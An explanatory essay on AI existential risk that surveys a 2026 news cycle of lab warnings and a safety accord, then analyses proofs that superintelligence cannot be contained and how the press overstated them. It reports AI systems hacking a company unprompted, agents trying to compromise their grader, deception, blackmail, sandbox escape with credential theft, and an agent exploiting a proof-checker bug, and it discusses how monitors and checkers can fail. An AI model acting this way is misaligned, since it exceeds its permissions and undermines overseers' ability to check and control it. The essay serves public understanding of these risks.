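# Public reactions to AI existential risk in the news and online, compared with expert views

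## What is the debate about, and who takes part in it?

The debate over existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether future AI systems could kill everyone or cause a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that would design better machines and far surpass human intelligence. For the next half-century, mostly philosophers, novelists and a handful of computer scientists discussed the subject, but it has since become front-page news. In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, resigned with a series of posts about the danger. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

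### The claim

Most of the worry is about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, from science to persuasion to running a company.

The usual argument for existential risk starts from how developers make AI systems. They adjust billions of numbers inside the system until it does well on the tasks they score it on, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and they only partly understand the inner workings of the result. The system may have learned the aim they had in mind, or some other aim that happened to go along with good scores during training. Such a mismatch is a nuisance in a weak system but could be fatal in one that can out-plan people, since almost any aim is easier to reach with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch the system off. People would lose because they were in the way, not because the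 system hated them, and if they lost badly enough they would get no second attempt.

A slower version involves no takeover. Companies, armies and governments hand one decision after another to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or quicker, until people can no longer take the decisions back. This would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

The terms "alignment" and "the control problem" come up often in this debate. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The control problem is the wider question of how people could keep a system more capable than themselves from doing harm. Alignment is one possible answer. Others are confining the system, watching it closely, keeping a working off switch, or not building it.

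Many insiders think the matter is urgent because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors and so speed up progress. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote in early September 2026 that internal results had made him more confident that the current pace of progress could extend into recursive self-improvement, as Financial Express reported in *'AI could kill all humans'*. He also doubts that "as good as a human at everything" is the right threshold to watch for. He argued, in a passage CBS News quoted in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, that an AI becomes very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses enough human abilities, even if it lacks others.

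There is some evidence for the middle steps of this argument, but none yet for the last, in which AI overpowers humanity. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a model it was testing had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, on its own, and within weeks Anthropic and Meta acknowledged hacks by their own systems. Financial Express also lists laboratory findings: deceptive behaviour in stress tests, blackmail in simulated settings, and a model that broke out of a simulated enclosure and stole credentials to finish its task. The newspaper cautions that such controlled tests do not show that today's systems can escape into the real world. That is a fair caution about the tests, but the hacks reached real computers. Still, overpowering humanity would take far more than breaking into a company's network, so a person can accept that all these incidents happened and reject the argument's conclusion.

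People in the field often express their worry as a p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe. The best-known recent example comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. In September 2026 he wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Several outlets reported this as a 10% chance that AI "could" kill everyone, which hedges twice, since the figure is most naturally read as the probability that it will. Hubinger specified an outcome and a period, but other people's figures often include permanent disempowerment or have no end date, so two people who give the same number may still disagree about much of the risk. Nobody can check these figures against past cases, because there are none. They are considered personal judgements, and Hubinger's was his own, not Anthropic's.

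In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern the systems. If he is right, a p(doom) given on its own omits an important assumption about what everyone else will do.

### The people in the debate

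The debate includes at least six groups that need to be distinguished, because researchers learn about each in a different way and each is unrepresentative in a different direction. News stories tend to combine them into "the public" and "experts".

People who comment online are self-selected. When a user of Free Republic, a conservative American forum, reposted the New York Times story *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* by Isaac (2026), the thread carried two keywords, "aiscaremongering", which reads as dismissal, and "2late", which reads as something like despair. These keywords don't show how common either view is, even among the forum's users, most of whom presumably read the headline without responding.

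Poll respondents represent the general public much better than online commenters do, because pollsters try to pick or weight them so that the sample resembles the whole population, including people who would never post a comment. But respondents answer questions that somebody else thought of. Worry that people express when a question names the danger is prompted concern, which can be sincere even if they never think about the danger on an ordinary day.

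AI researchers at large are people who publish on AI in general, and most of them do not work on safety. Unlike most commenters and poll respondents, they know how the systems work, but being able to build a technology does not necessarily make them good at predicting its effects on the world. AI safety researchers, whose main work is preventing harm from advanced AI, know the arguments about the danger far better. However, many entered the field because they already found those arguments convincing, and people who come to think the danger isn't real have little reason to stay, so a high average p(doom) among safety researchers partly reflects who chooses to work in the field.

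Forecasters join the debate from outside AI research. A superforecaster is a person with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, which most AI researchers lack. But that record comes from questions answered within months or a few years, such as those about elections and prices, and nobody has a record of predicting human extinction.

Company leaders see the most advanced models first and have the most money at stake. They can benefit from warning about AI, which can make a product look powerful or invite rules that burden smaller rivals, and from reassuring the public, which keeps regulators away. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that when Amodei called for a slower race, his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Such incentives are a good reason not to take a chief executive's word as the view of the field, though they do not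 settle whether Amodei's warning is true.

So we can't reliably infer public indifference from a scornful comment thread, or agreement among computer scientists from a letter signed by laboratory staff. Some people also fall between the groups. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation began the events of September 2026, worked on making AI systems more capable, not on safety. His area was pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data.

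### Public warnings from 2014 to 2025

The modern warnings began in 2014 with *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. It argued at length that a machine much cleverer than people might be impossible to correct once it was running. That December, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Hawking's remark reached many more people than Bostrom's argument, and for years afterwards many news readers encountered the idea as something a famous physicist had said.

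ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, brought the subject to a mass audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed it, but the laboratories did not pause. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, issued the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence describing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contained no demand, which probably made people more willing to sign. Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

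In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should agree to stop its development. They presented death as the expected result, whereas the 2023 statement had asked for attention to a risk.

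### September 2026

A year later, the warnings were coming from inside the companies. CBS News reported that in July, before Coxon resigned, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. Amodei, Pachocki and other senior figures signed a July statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* in the Greek outlet Insider.gr. The signatories wrote that society might need the option of gaining more time, and that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone.

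On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Hindustan Times printed much of the thread in *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, that this was "not a marketing stunt", and that executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private. He said they keep building it because many people at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes, while those at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first. He was optimistic about coordination between companies, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

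The thread was less sweeping than some of its coverage. Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also objected to private companies making such a decision alone.

Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% and added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. In a follow-up, he said that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Anyone who responded that today's chatbots are no threat to humanity was therefore agreeing with him on that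 point, perhaps unknowingly.

Politicians and other scientists joined the debate at once. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC she was shocked and suggested that some of the statements might reflect public relations or marketing pressure before the companies' stock market listings, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Could Pose Existential Risk*. That Friday, Joe Benton, who had recently left Anthropic's safety team, wrote that humanity "may not survive this transition".

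On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry, including at Anthropic. His second was the Hugging Face affair, in which, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He was forecasting hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, not extinction.

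He proposed a slowdown well short of a halt. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, including desks, badges and laptops. Anthropic promised to do this unilaterally. The US government might waive antitrust rules so that American companies could agree on safety standards. Democratic governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, so that China did not speed up while American companies held back. The aim was to gain "even an extra year or two", according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they agreed.

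In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay on the politics of a proposed AI slowdown, Alberto writes that President Donald Trump refused a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding back a new model, Astra 6.1, that had failed its internal safety standards. The next day, at the White House, Trump signed a voluntary accord with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent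 external auditor, and set up an independent board committee to receive the reports. None of these measures limits how fast a company may advance. NDTV Profit noted in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) that the accord has no penalties and leaves open who picks the auditors. Trump called it "morally binding". In Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026), Musk described it as "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than each company grading only its own.

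Outside experts disagreed about the accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quoted one computer scientist at the University of Southern California who saw a balance between innovation and regulation, and another who was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their writing. In official American usage, the term now covers any AI, including the chatbot the government launched that day to help people find public services, but Hubinger and Coxon use it to mean a machine that does not exist yet.

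Alberto observes that reactions to Amodei's essay ranged from calling it a marketing ploy before the share sale to calling its proposal far too weak. The month's news cannot show how many people held each view, or which groups they came from. In US polls that autumn, most people said they were worried, and surveys find the experts divided, so the debate does not simply set a dismissive public against worried experts. Who dismisses the risk, who does not, and on what grounds?

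## What do the results on uncontrollable AI prove?

Some news stories report that scientists have shown superintelligent AI to be uncontrollable. Judging whether indifference is a reasonable response requires knowing what the scientists showed. Two very different works led to such stories. One is a short mathematical proof that builds on a theorem from 1936. The other is a long survey by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, who thinks that people who want to build advanced AI should first have to prove they can control it. Both are control-impossibility results, meaning theorems or arguments that conclude that no method can guarantee control of a superintelligence.

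### The halting problem

The proof relies on the halting problem, which goes back to a 1936 paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing. The problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, because a program that is still going after a year may stop the next day or never. Turing showed that no program can answer the question correctly for every program and input.

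To see why, suppose such a program, H, exists. We could then write a program G that takes the code of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code. G then does the opposite of the prediction, running forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". When G is given its own code, it does the opposite of whatever H predicts for it, so H is wrong about at least one program. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares H to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel. An author who looks up the entry and then does the opposite makes the catalogue wrong.

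Computer scientists call a question undecidable when no single procedure gives the right answer in every case. Individual cases can still be easy; for example, a one-line program that prints "hello" will clearly stop.

### From halting to harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) turned this into a result about dangerous AI. Their 2016 preprint of the same title contains the same proof.

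The argument starts from a generous assumption, that programmers know exactly what counts as harm and can write it down. Suppose there is a checker, Harm(R, D), which returns "true" if running program R on data D would harm people and "false" otherwise. A controller could use it to block every harmful run and allow the rest.

Now take any program T with any input I, and build a new program, HaltHarm, with two steps:

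1. Run T on I, sealed off from the outside world.
2. Carry out an instruction that harms people.

T cannot hurt anyone from inside its seal, and HaltHarm reaches the second step only if T stops. So:

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true exactly when T stops on input I.

Anyone with the checker could therefore find out whether any given program stops by putting that program inside HaltHarm and running the checker on HaltHarm. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

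The authors bring superintelligence into the proof with a further assumption, that a superintelligence could run any program. Predicting its behaviour would then include predicting the behaviour of every program, so they conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable".

The proof also works for properties other than harm. In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a much more general theorem. It says that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it behaves that way. Examples include "never harms anyone" and "never outputs the letter X". The theorem covers only behaviour, so a procedure can still easily check other properties, such as the length of a program's code. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) observes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that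 this is little help here, because safety is about what a system does.

So a perfect harm checker is impossible for the same reason as a perfect letter-X checker, and this was as true of software in 1953 as it is of AI. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They doubt that we could be as relaxed about a superintelligence. That doubt seems reasonable to me, given what such a machine could do, but it is a judgement about superintelligence that doesn't follow from the theorem.

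### What the proof assumes

The proof needs a checker that handles every program, because HaltHarm, with an arbitrary T inside it, has to be among the programs it judges. If the checker may leave some programs out, the contradiction disappears. Busy beavers, which Alfonseca and colleagues discuss, show how much this matters. A busy beaver is a simple machine that writes as many symbols as it can before stopping. The one with five internal states stops after 47,176,870 steps, and when the paper came out, nobody had managed to prove that about 40 other five-state machines run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof. The general question of whether a program stops remains undecidable, but people answered this part of it by studying particular machines.

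The proof also applies only to a checker that always answers yes or no and is always right. The contradiction doesn't arise if the checker may answer "I can't tell" or may sometimes be wrong. The journal version, though not the preprint, acknowledges that practical methods could get by with approximate answers. At best, it says, the error rate could be made as small as you like but never zero.

Their definition of containment is just as strict. A controller has to block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A superintelligence on a sealed computer whose output nobody ever reads might harm no one, but it would not count as contained, because its owners would be blocking all its useful work too. The theorem rules out perfectly sorting a superintelligence's actions into harmful and harmless, but it leaves open whether people could lock such a machine away.

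The proofs also assume unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. A machine with n bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ different states, so a checker could in principle follow it until it either did harm or repeated a state, after which it would repeat the same cycle forever. Strictly speaking, then, the halting problem does not apply to real machines. But this helps little in practice, because even 300 bits, less than a typical sentence of text takes up, allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Kang and Kim (2026) conclude in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that for anyone defending a real system, a finite number of that size is practically the same as infinity.

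Limiting how long programs can run does not help much either. Suppose every program may run for one hour, and the checker must predict whether it will do harm in that time. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Any checker that finishes well before the hour is up gets this program wrong. A checker that is right about every program must therefore sometimes take about as long as running the program itself.

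The last assumption is that a superintelligence may run any program. Critics have focused on this assumption and on the requirement that the checker cover every case.

### The reply from Cambridge

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), accepts the theorem but rejects the conclusion that safe superintelligence is impossible. The researchers are unlikely to take the danger lightly, since they study such dangers for a living.

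They mainly argue that developers only have to judge the program they are building, not arbitrary programs. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, engineers reason successfully about particular pieces of code every day, and some have even proved that an operating system does what its specification requires.

The reply to the point about arbitrary programs is that a machine able to run them need not do so. A person with pencil and paper could also work through any program, as Turing noted, but people choose what to work on for reasons. Designers could likewise build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated a similar objection. They accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those for train scheduling, but they think a machine meant to help with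 epidemics, poverty and climate change cannot be restricted in that way. They give no proof of this, and CSER answers that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary either.

CSER's argument is logically sound, but the practical situation is less reassuring. Developers have no readable code for what a modern AI model has learned, and AI agents now routinely write and run new programs. Developers could forbid this, but the agents would lose much of their value. CSER's researchers themselves warn that complex programs can have unintended consequences, which they call "a great potential source of risk".

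Melo and colleagues sketch a design that could be checked. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI, performs a fixed number of operations to turn one input into one output, so it always stops. Designers could then add a judge, a second program that inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless stock answer. The combined system would never give an output that the judge rejects, and designers wouldn't have to predict the network's outputs. Putting the model in a loop so that it can act as an agent removes the guarantee that it stops, but designers can restore it by limiting the number of steps.

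The judge has to be a program that can recognise harm in, say, ten thousand lines of unfamiliar code, and writing that program is most of the original problem. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier version of the paper, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) say that making alignment decidable does not solve alignment.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that even a successful check holds only for the system as it stands, and the AI may then rewrite itself. Applying Rice's theorem to the property "stays safe after the next rewrite" shows that no procedure can decide this for every system. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can have a lasting safety certificate. As stated, the conclusion does not follow because, again, the lack of a method that works for every self-modifying system does not mean that no such system can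 be proved safe. For example, a program that rewrites itself every midnight to print the new date never stops changing what it does, but it is easy to prove that it will remain harmless. A self-improving superintelligence would be a far harder case.

### A cautious checker

Suppose we give up on sorting every program correctly and build a checker that approves a program only when it finds a proof that the program never carries out the harmful instruction. If it finds no proof within some time limit, it rejects the program. Here is how it would treat four small programs.

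1. *Print "I am not dangerous" and stop.* The checker approves it. The harmful instruction does not occur anywhere in the code.
2. *Start at 0 and keep adding 2 forever. If the total is ever odd, do harm.* This program contains the harmful instruction and never stops, but the checker can approve it too. The total starts out even, adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, and an even total never triggers the harm. Those three facts cover infinitely many steps. Kang and Kim describe this as the usual shape of a safety proof.
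3. *Go through the even numbers from 4 upwards. On finding one that is not the sum of two primes, do harm.* The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which says that there is no such number. Nobody has found one below four quintillion, and nobody has proved the conjecture. The checker refuses.
4. *Run the checker on this program. If it approves, do harm.* The checker has to refuse, because approval would make the program harmful. After the refusal the program does nothing, so the checker has turned away a harmless program.

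The third and fourth programs come from Pérez-Acle, who also shows that any checker that never approves a harmful program must reject infinitely many safe ones. Better engineering can reduce these rejections but not eliminate them. Many people unknowingly use software with this trade-off already. The eBPF verifier in the Linux operating system admits small extension programs to the core of the system only if it can prove them safe, so it rejects some harmless ones.

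A long test run is much easier than a proof, but a program can pass it and still do harm later. For example, a program could go through the square numbers and do harm when it reaches one million. In Pérez-Acle's simulation, a program of this kind behaved perfectly for 1,000 steps and did harm at step 1,001.

Such cases are rare among programs that nobody designed to be difficult. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were harmful. A test of eight steps missed up to 30% of the harmful ones, depending on their length, but a test of 128 steps missed none. We can learn little about AI from random programs, though, because the hard cases are those that somebody has written to defeat the checker, and the worry about superintelligence is that it might work against the people checking it. Even then, it would hardly need to exploit the halting problem, since fooling a tired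 reviewer is easier.

### Yampolskiy's argument

Computer scientists normally make sure that a problem is not unsolvable before they spend years on it. For *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) searched the literature on AI control and found no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the problem has a solution. He argues that those who say it does must prove it. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and holds that partial safety is not good enough when a single failure could leave no chance to recover.

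Yampolskiy also tries to show that control is impossible. He begins by distinguishing four types of control, using the example of a self-driving car that is told, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that you want a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for orders and takes you to the gym because exercise would do you good. With each successive type, the car relies less on your words and more on its own judgement. Yampolskiy argues that explicit control exposes people to their own bad orders, that delegated control means they are no longer in charge, and that the types in between only trade some safety for some control.

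That trade-off is real, and anyone who has employed a person cleverer than themselves has met a mild form of it. But it is weaker as a proof that control is impossible. Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox, the order "Disobey!", which a machine can neither obey nor disobey without contradiction. This shows that no machine can follow every conceivable order, but no person can either, and replying "that order makes no sense" would not make a machine a threat.

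Most of the paper surveys known limits in many fields, from control theory to software verification and ethics. For example, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, two researchers in cybernetics, proved roughly that the best and simplest regulator of a system must contain a model of that system. Yampolskiy infers that people could not regulate a superintelligence, because they could not model it. Ashby also showed that a regulator that reacts to errors can never be perfect, since it needs some error to react to. A thermostat is such a regulator, and it heats a house well enough. To turn limits like these into a proof, one would have to show that keeping a superintelligence from doing serious harm requires what each theorem rules out. For the most part, the survey shows only that perfect control would require it.

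Yampolskiy answers that this problem requires a perfect solution. In a later interview, which *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down into its premises, he compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that guaranteeing control would mean writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug, and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more, with no second chance. But physics rules out perpetual motion, whereas bug-free software at that scale has merely never been achieved. His argument also assumes that every bug could be fatal, though engineers usually try to design systems so that several safeguards must fail at once to cause a disaster.

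### "No proof that we can" and "proof that we can't"

Yampolskiy claims both that nobody has proved AI to be controllable and that a safe design for superintelligence does not exist. He puts the second claim most strongly in his publisher's announcement of a book on the subject, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, where he says "no such design is possible". This claim needs its own proof, because the lack of a proof that AI can be controlled doesn't show that it can't be. Goldbach's conjecture is also unproved, but mathematicians don't conclude from this that it is false.

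Yampolskiy quotes a distinction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People call something impossible either when they have a mathematical proof from stated axioms or when they cannot see any way to do it. Yampolskiy aims to show the first kind of impossibility but provides good evidence only for the second. That evidence still deserves respect, because he has spent a career on the problem. He told the writer Claire Berlinski that he might be wrong and hoped he was, which suggests that he does not regard his conclusion as mathematically proven.

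The argument about the burden of proof still holds, because it does not depend on control being impossible. Societies already ask the makers of aircraft and medicines to show that their products are acceptably safe, rather than waiting for critics to prove them deadly. They ask for strong evidence, whereas Yampolskiy asks for certainty because the stakes are so high. Whether he is right to do so depends on how much risk people should accept in exchange for the benefits of AI, which is not a mathematical question.

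### Consequences for safety work

The halting-problem result means that people who work on AI safety should not look for a universal checker or expect one AI to guarantee zero risk from every other. They can still build systems out of parts they understand, reject whatever they cannot verify, limit how long a program runs, or intercept forbidden actions as they happen. Interception would stop even HaltHarm, because a monitor can block the harmful instruction without predicting whether the program will reach it. However, a monitor protects only the routes it watches, and the claim that a program has no other way out is again a claim about every possible case.

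Kang and Kim list four risks that remain even with a safety proof. The program that checks the proof may have a bug, the underlying mathematical theory may be inconsistent, the formal definition of safety may miss what people meant by it, and the system in use may differ from the one in the proof. AI systems have already found bugs in Lean, a widely used proof checker, and one OpenAI agent exploited such a bug to "prove" a falsehood. For AI, the definition of safety is probably the hardest of the four to get right, because "do not harm people" is much vaguer than "do not write to this part of memory".

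A cautious checker would currently have to refuse every leading AI model, because nobody can give it an adequate definition of harm or a proof that the model will avoid harm. Those refusals wouldn't mean the models are dangerous, just as refusing the fourth toy program didn't mean that program was dangerous. But confidence in the models has to come from tests, monitoring and a partial understanding of how they work, rather than from proof. Yampolskiy's practical advice suits this situation better than his strongest claims do. He wants systems that people can limit, inspect and undo, would consider moratoriums and partial bans, and calls for more safety research, arguing that it can make AI safer even if it never makes it perfectly safe.

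## How did the news report these results?

The halting-problem proof appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in January 2021, and within days news sites were reporting that nobody could control a superintelligent AI. The proof shows that no checker can correctly sort every possible program into harmful and harmless. Most of the coverage went well beyond that. The authors and their press office overstated the result first, and journalists exaggerated it further.

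### From the abstract to the headline

Alfonseca and colleagues argued in the abstract of their 2016 preprint that "such containment" was impossible in principle, and called the simulations it would need "infeasible". In the 2021 abstract, they changed "such containment" to "total containment" and "infeasible" to "impossible". "Impossible" makes the claim stronger, but "total" narrows it and keeps the abstract close to what the proof supports. The title, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, has no such qualifier. They say on the seventh page, after the proof, that practical methods might get the error rate as low as anyone likes, though never to zero.

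Two of the six authors worked at an institute of the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation, which put out a press release titled *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The press release changes "We argue" to "shows", and total containment to control. The second change matters more, because controlling a machine, in ordinary speech, includes guarding it, inspecting it, switching it off and locking it in a room, and the proof doesn't rule out any of those. The press release also omits the remark about error rates. Near the end, it keeps the accurate statement that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would harm the world, but a reader would need to know some computability theory to notice how much weaker this is than the headline.

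The release also describes the work several times as "theoretical calculations". The proof is an argument by contradiction and contains no calculations in the usual sense, but later coverage repeated the description. A later headline at ScienceAlert, a popular science site, began "Calculations Suggest", and the article's 2023 text describes the scientists as crunching numbers. A blog by the 311 Institute, which reuses ScienceAlert's wording, turned the proof into an experiment run by "scientists in the US", although most of the authors worked in Spain or Germany.

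The release relies on a quotation from co-author Iyad Rahwan to explain why control is impossible. He said that an algorithm commanding an AI not to destroy the world could accidentally halt its own operations, and nobody would know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped. This loosely describes a checker that runs a program to see what it does and waits forever for the answer. The actual proof is hard to work out from this description, and some journalists supplied their own reasons.

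ScienceAlert's writer explained that controlling a superintelligence would require simulating it, and that people cannot simulate what they cannot comprehend. The proof doesn't use this argument, though it may be a decent one. HaltHarm, the program the proof depends on, has two steps that anyone can comprehend. Later, the writer comes close to the theorem by saying we cannot be "absolutely sure either way" whether a program meant to stop AI doing harm will halt, but concludes in the same sentence that the AI is "not containable". That doesn't follow, because being unable to prove that an AI is safe doesn't prove that it is unsafe.

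The point about cutting the machine off from the internet changed in a similar way as it was reported. Alfonseca and colleagues warn that completely isolating a superintelligence could mean giving up its benefits. The press office wrote that such ideas "have their limits". ScienceAlert wrote that the study "rejects this idea too".

Robitzki reported in *Scientists*, an article for the technology site Futurism, that humanity "will never be able to control" a superintelligent AI. The headline uses "impossible" and the picture caption "might be impossible", so one short article gives three levels of certainty. Robitzki's reason, that containment would need technology far more advanced than anything we can build today, doesn't support "never", because technology advances. The theorem, by contrast, applies to any ordinary computer, however fast.

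The Next Web (2021) was more careful, writing that the scientists had used their calculations "to argue" the point, keeping the phrase "no single algorithm" and quoting the abstract. Analytics India Magazine was less consistent. Its article gave the "terrifying conclusion" that containment "may not be possible" and added that control would be beyond human comprehension, while the summary above the article called total containment "mathematically impossible". The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that the research "quashes any hope" of detecting such an AI on the verge of its creation, in a story that survives as a Lifeboat Foundation repost, *Superintelligent AI May Be Impossible to Control; That’s the Good News* (2021). Alfonseca and colleagues had written that we "may not even know" when superintelligent machines have arrived, because Rice's theorem also rules out a general test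 for superintelligence. But people could notice that a particular machine outperforms every expert they put it against without having a test that works on every possible program.

Manuel Alfonseca, the paper's first author, gave the clearest statement of the result in an email to Synced, a site that covers AI research. "It can be controlled in some cases, but not all," he wrote, as quoted in Synced's *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?* Alfonseca thought the same would hold for an AI only as intelligent as a person, and asked whether a human being can be controlled in all circumstances. That plainly isn't possible, and societies manage anyway, though they have never had to manage someone far cleverer than everybody else. Synced still put the answer "No" in its headline.

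The table puts these wordings in order, from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| Where | Wording | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca, to Synced | controllable "in some cases, but not all" | control in every case |
| Abstract by Alfonseca and colleagues | "total containment is, in principle, impossible" | perfect containment |
| The Next Web | "no single algorithm" could calculate whether an AI would harm the world | a universal checker |
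| Analytics India Magazine | containing it "may not be possible" | containment, perhaps |
| IEEE Spectrum, via Lifeboat Foundation | "May Be Impossible to Control" | any control, perhaps |
| ScienceAlert | "Almost definitely not" | any control, almost certainly |
| Release by the Max Planck Society | "fundamentally impossible to control" | any control |
| Robitzki, in Futurism | humanity "will never be able to control" it | any control, ever |
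| 311 Institute | scientists "ran an experiment to prove" it | any control, on evidence that doesn't exist |

Some of the reports in the middle rows hedge the theorem when they should have narrowed its scope. ScienceDaily, which republishes press releases, likewise added "likely", but the theorem is certain. "Scientists prove that no checker can be right about every program" is firmer and narrower than "superintelligence may be impossible to control". A reader of the second version could reasonably suppose that more research might settle the matter, but more research cannot change the theorem, and the theorem never addressed whether superintelligence can be controlled.

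Several writers also reassured readers about timing. IEEE Spectrum reported that, by at least one estimate, the danger was "many decades" away, and Robitzki thought it "probably still a long way away". Alfonseca told Synced that even human-level AI might take another century or more, or might never arrive, in which case the theorem would be "just a theoretical exercise". These reassurances have aged worse than the rest of the coverage. The mathematics is as sound as it was in 2021, but by September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist was writing that the current pace of progress might continue into recursive self-improvement.

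### Five years of the same news

Researchers at CSER, in Cambridge, published their reply on 25 February 2021, partly because many popular summaries had presented the paper as proof that complex AI systems cannot be designed without unintended consequences. If that were right, they pointed out, it would make sense to cut funding for AI safety research, since its central problem would be unsolvable. They also held the authors partly responsible, writing that the paper's conclusions "are not clearly explained", and noted that the core of the argument went back to Rice in 1953.

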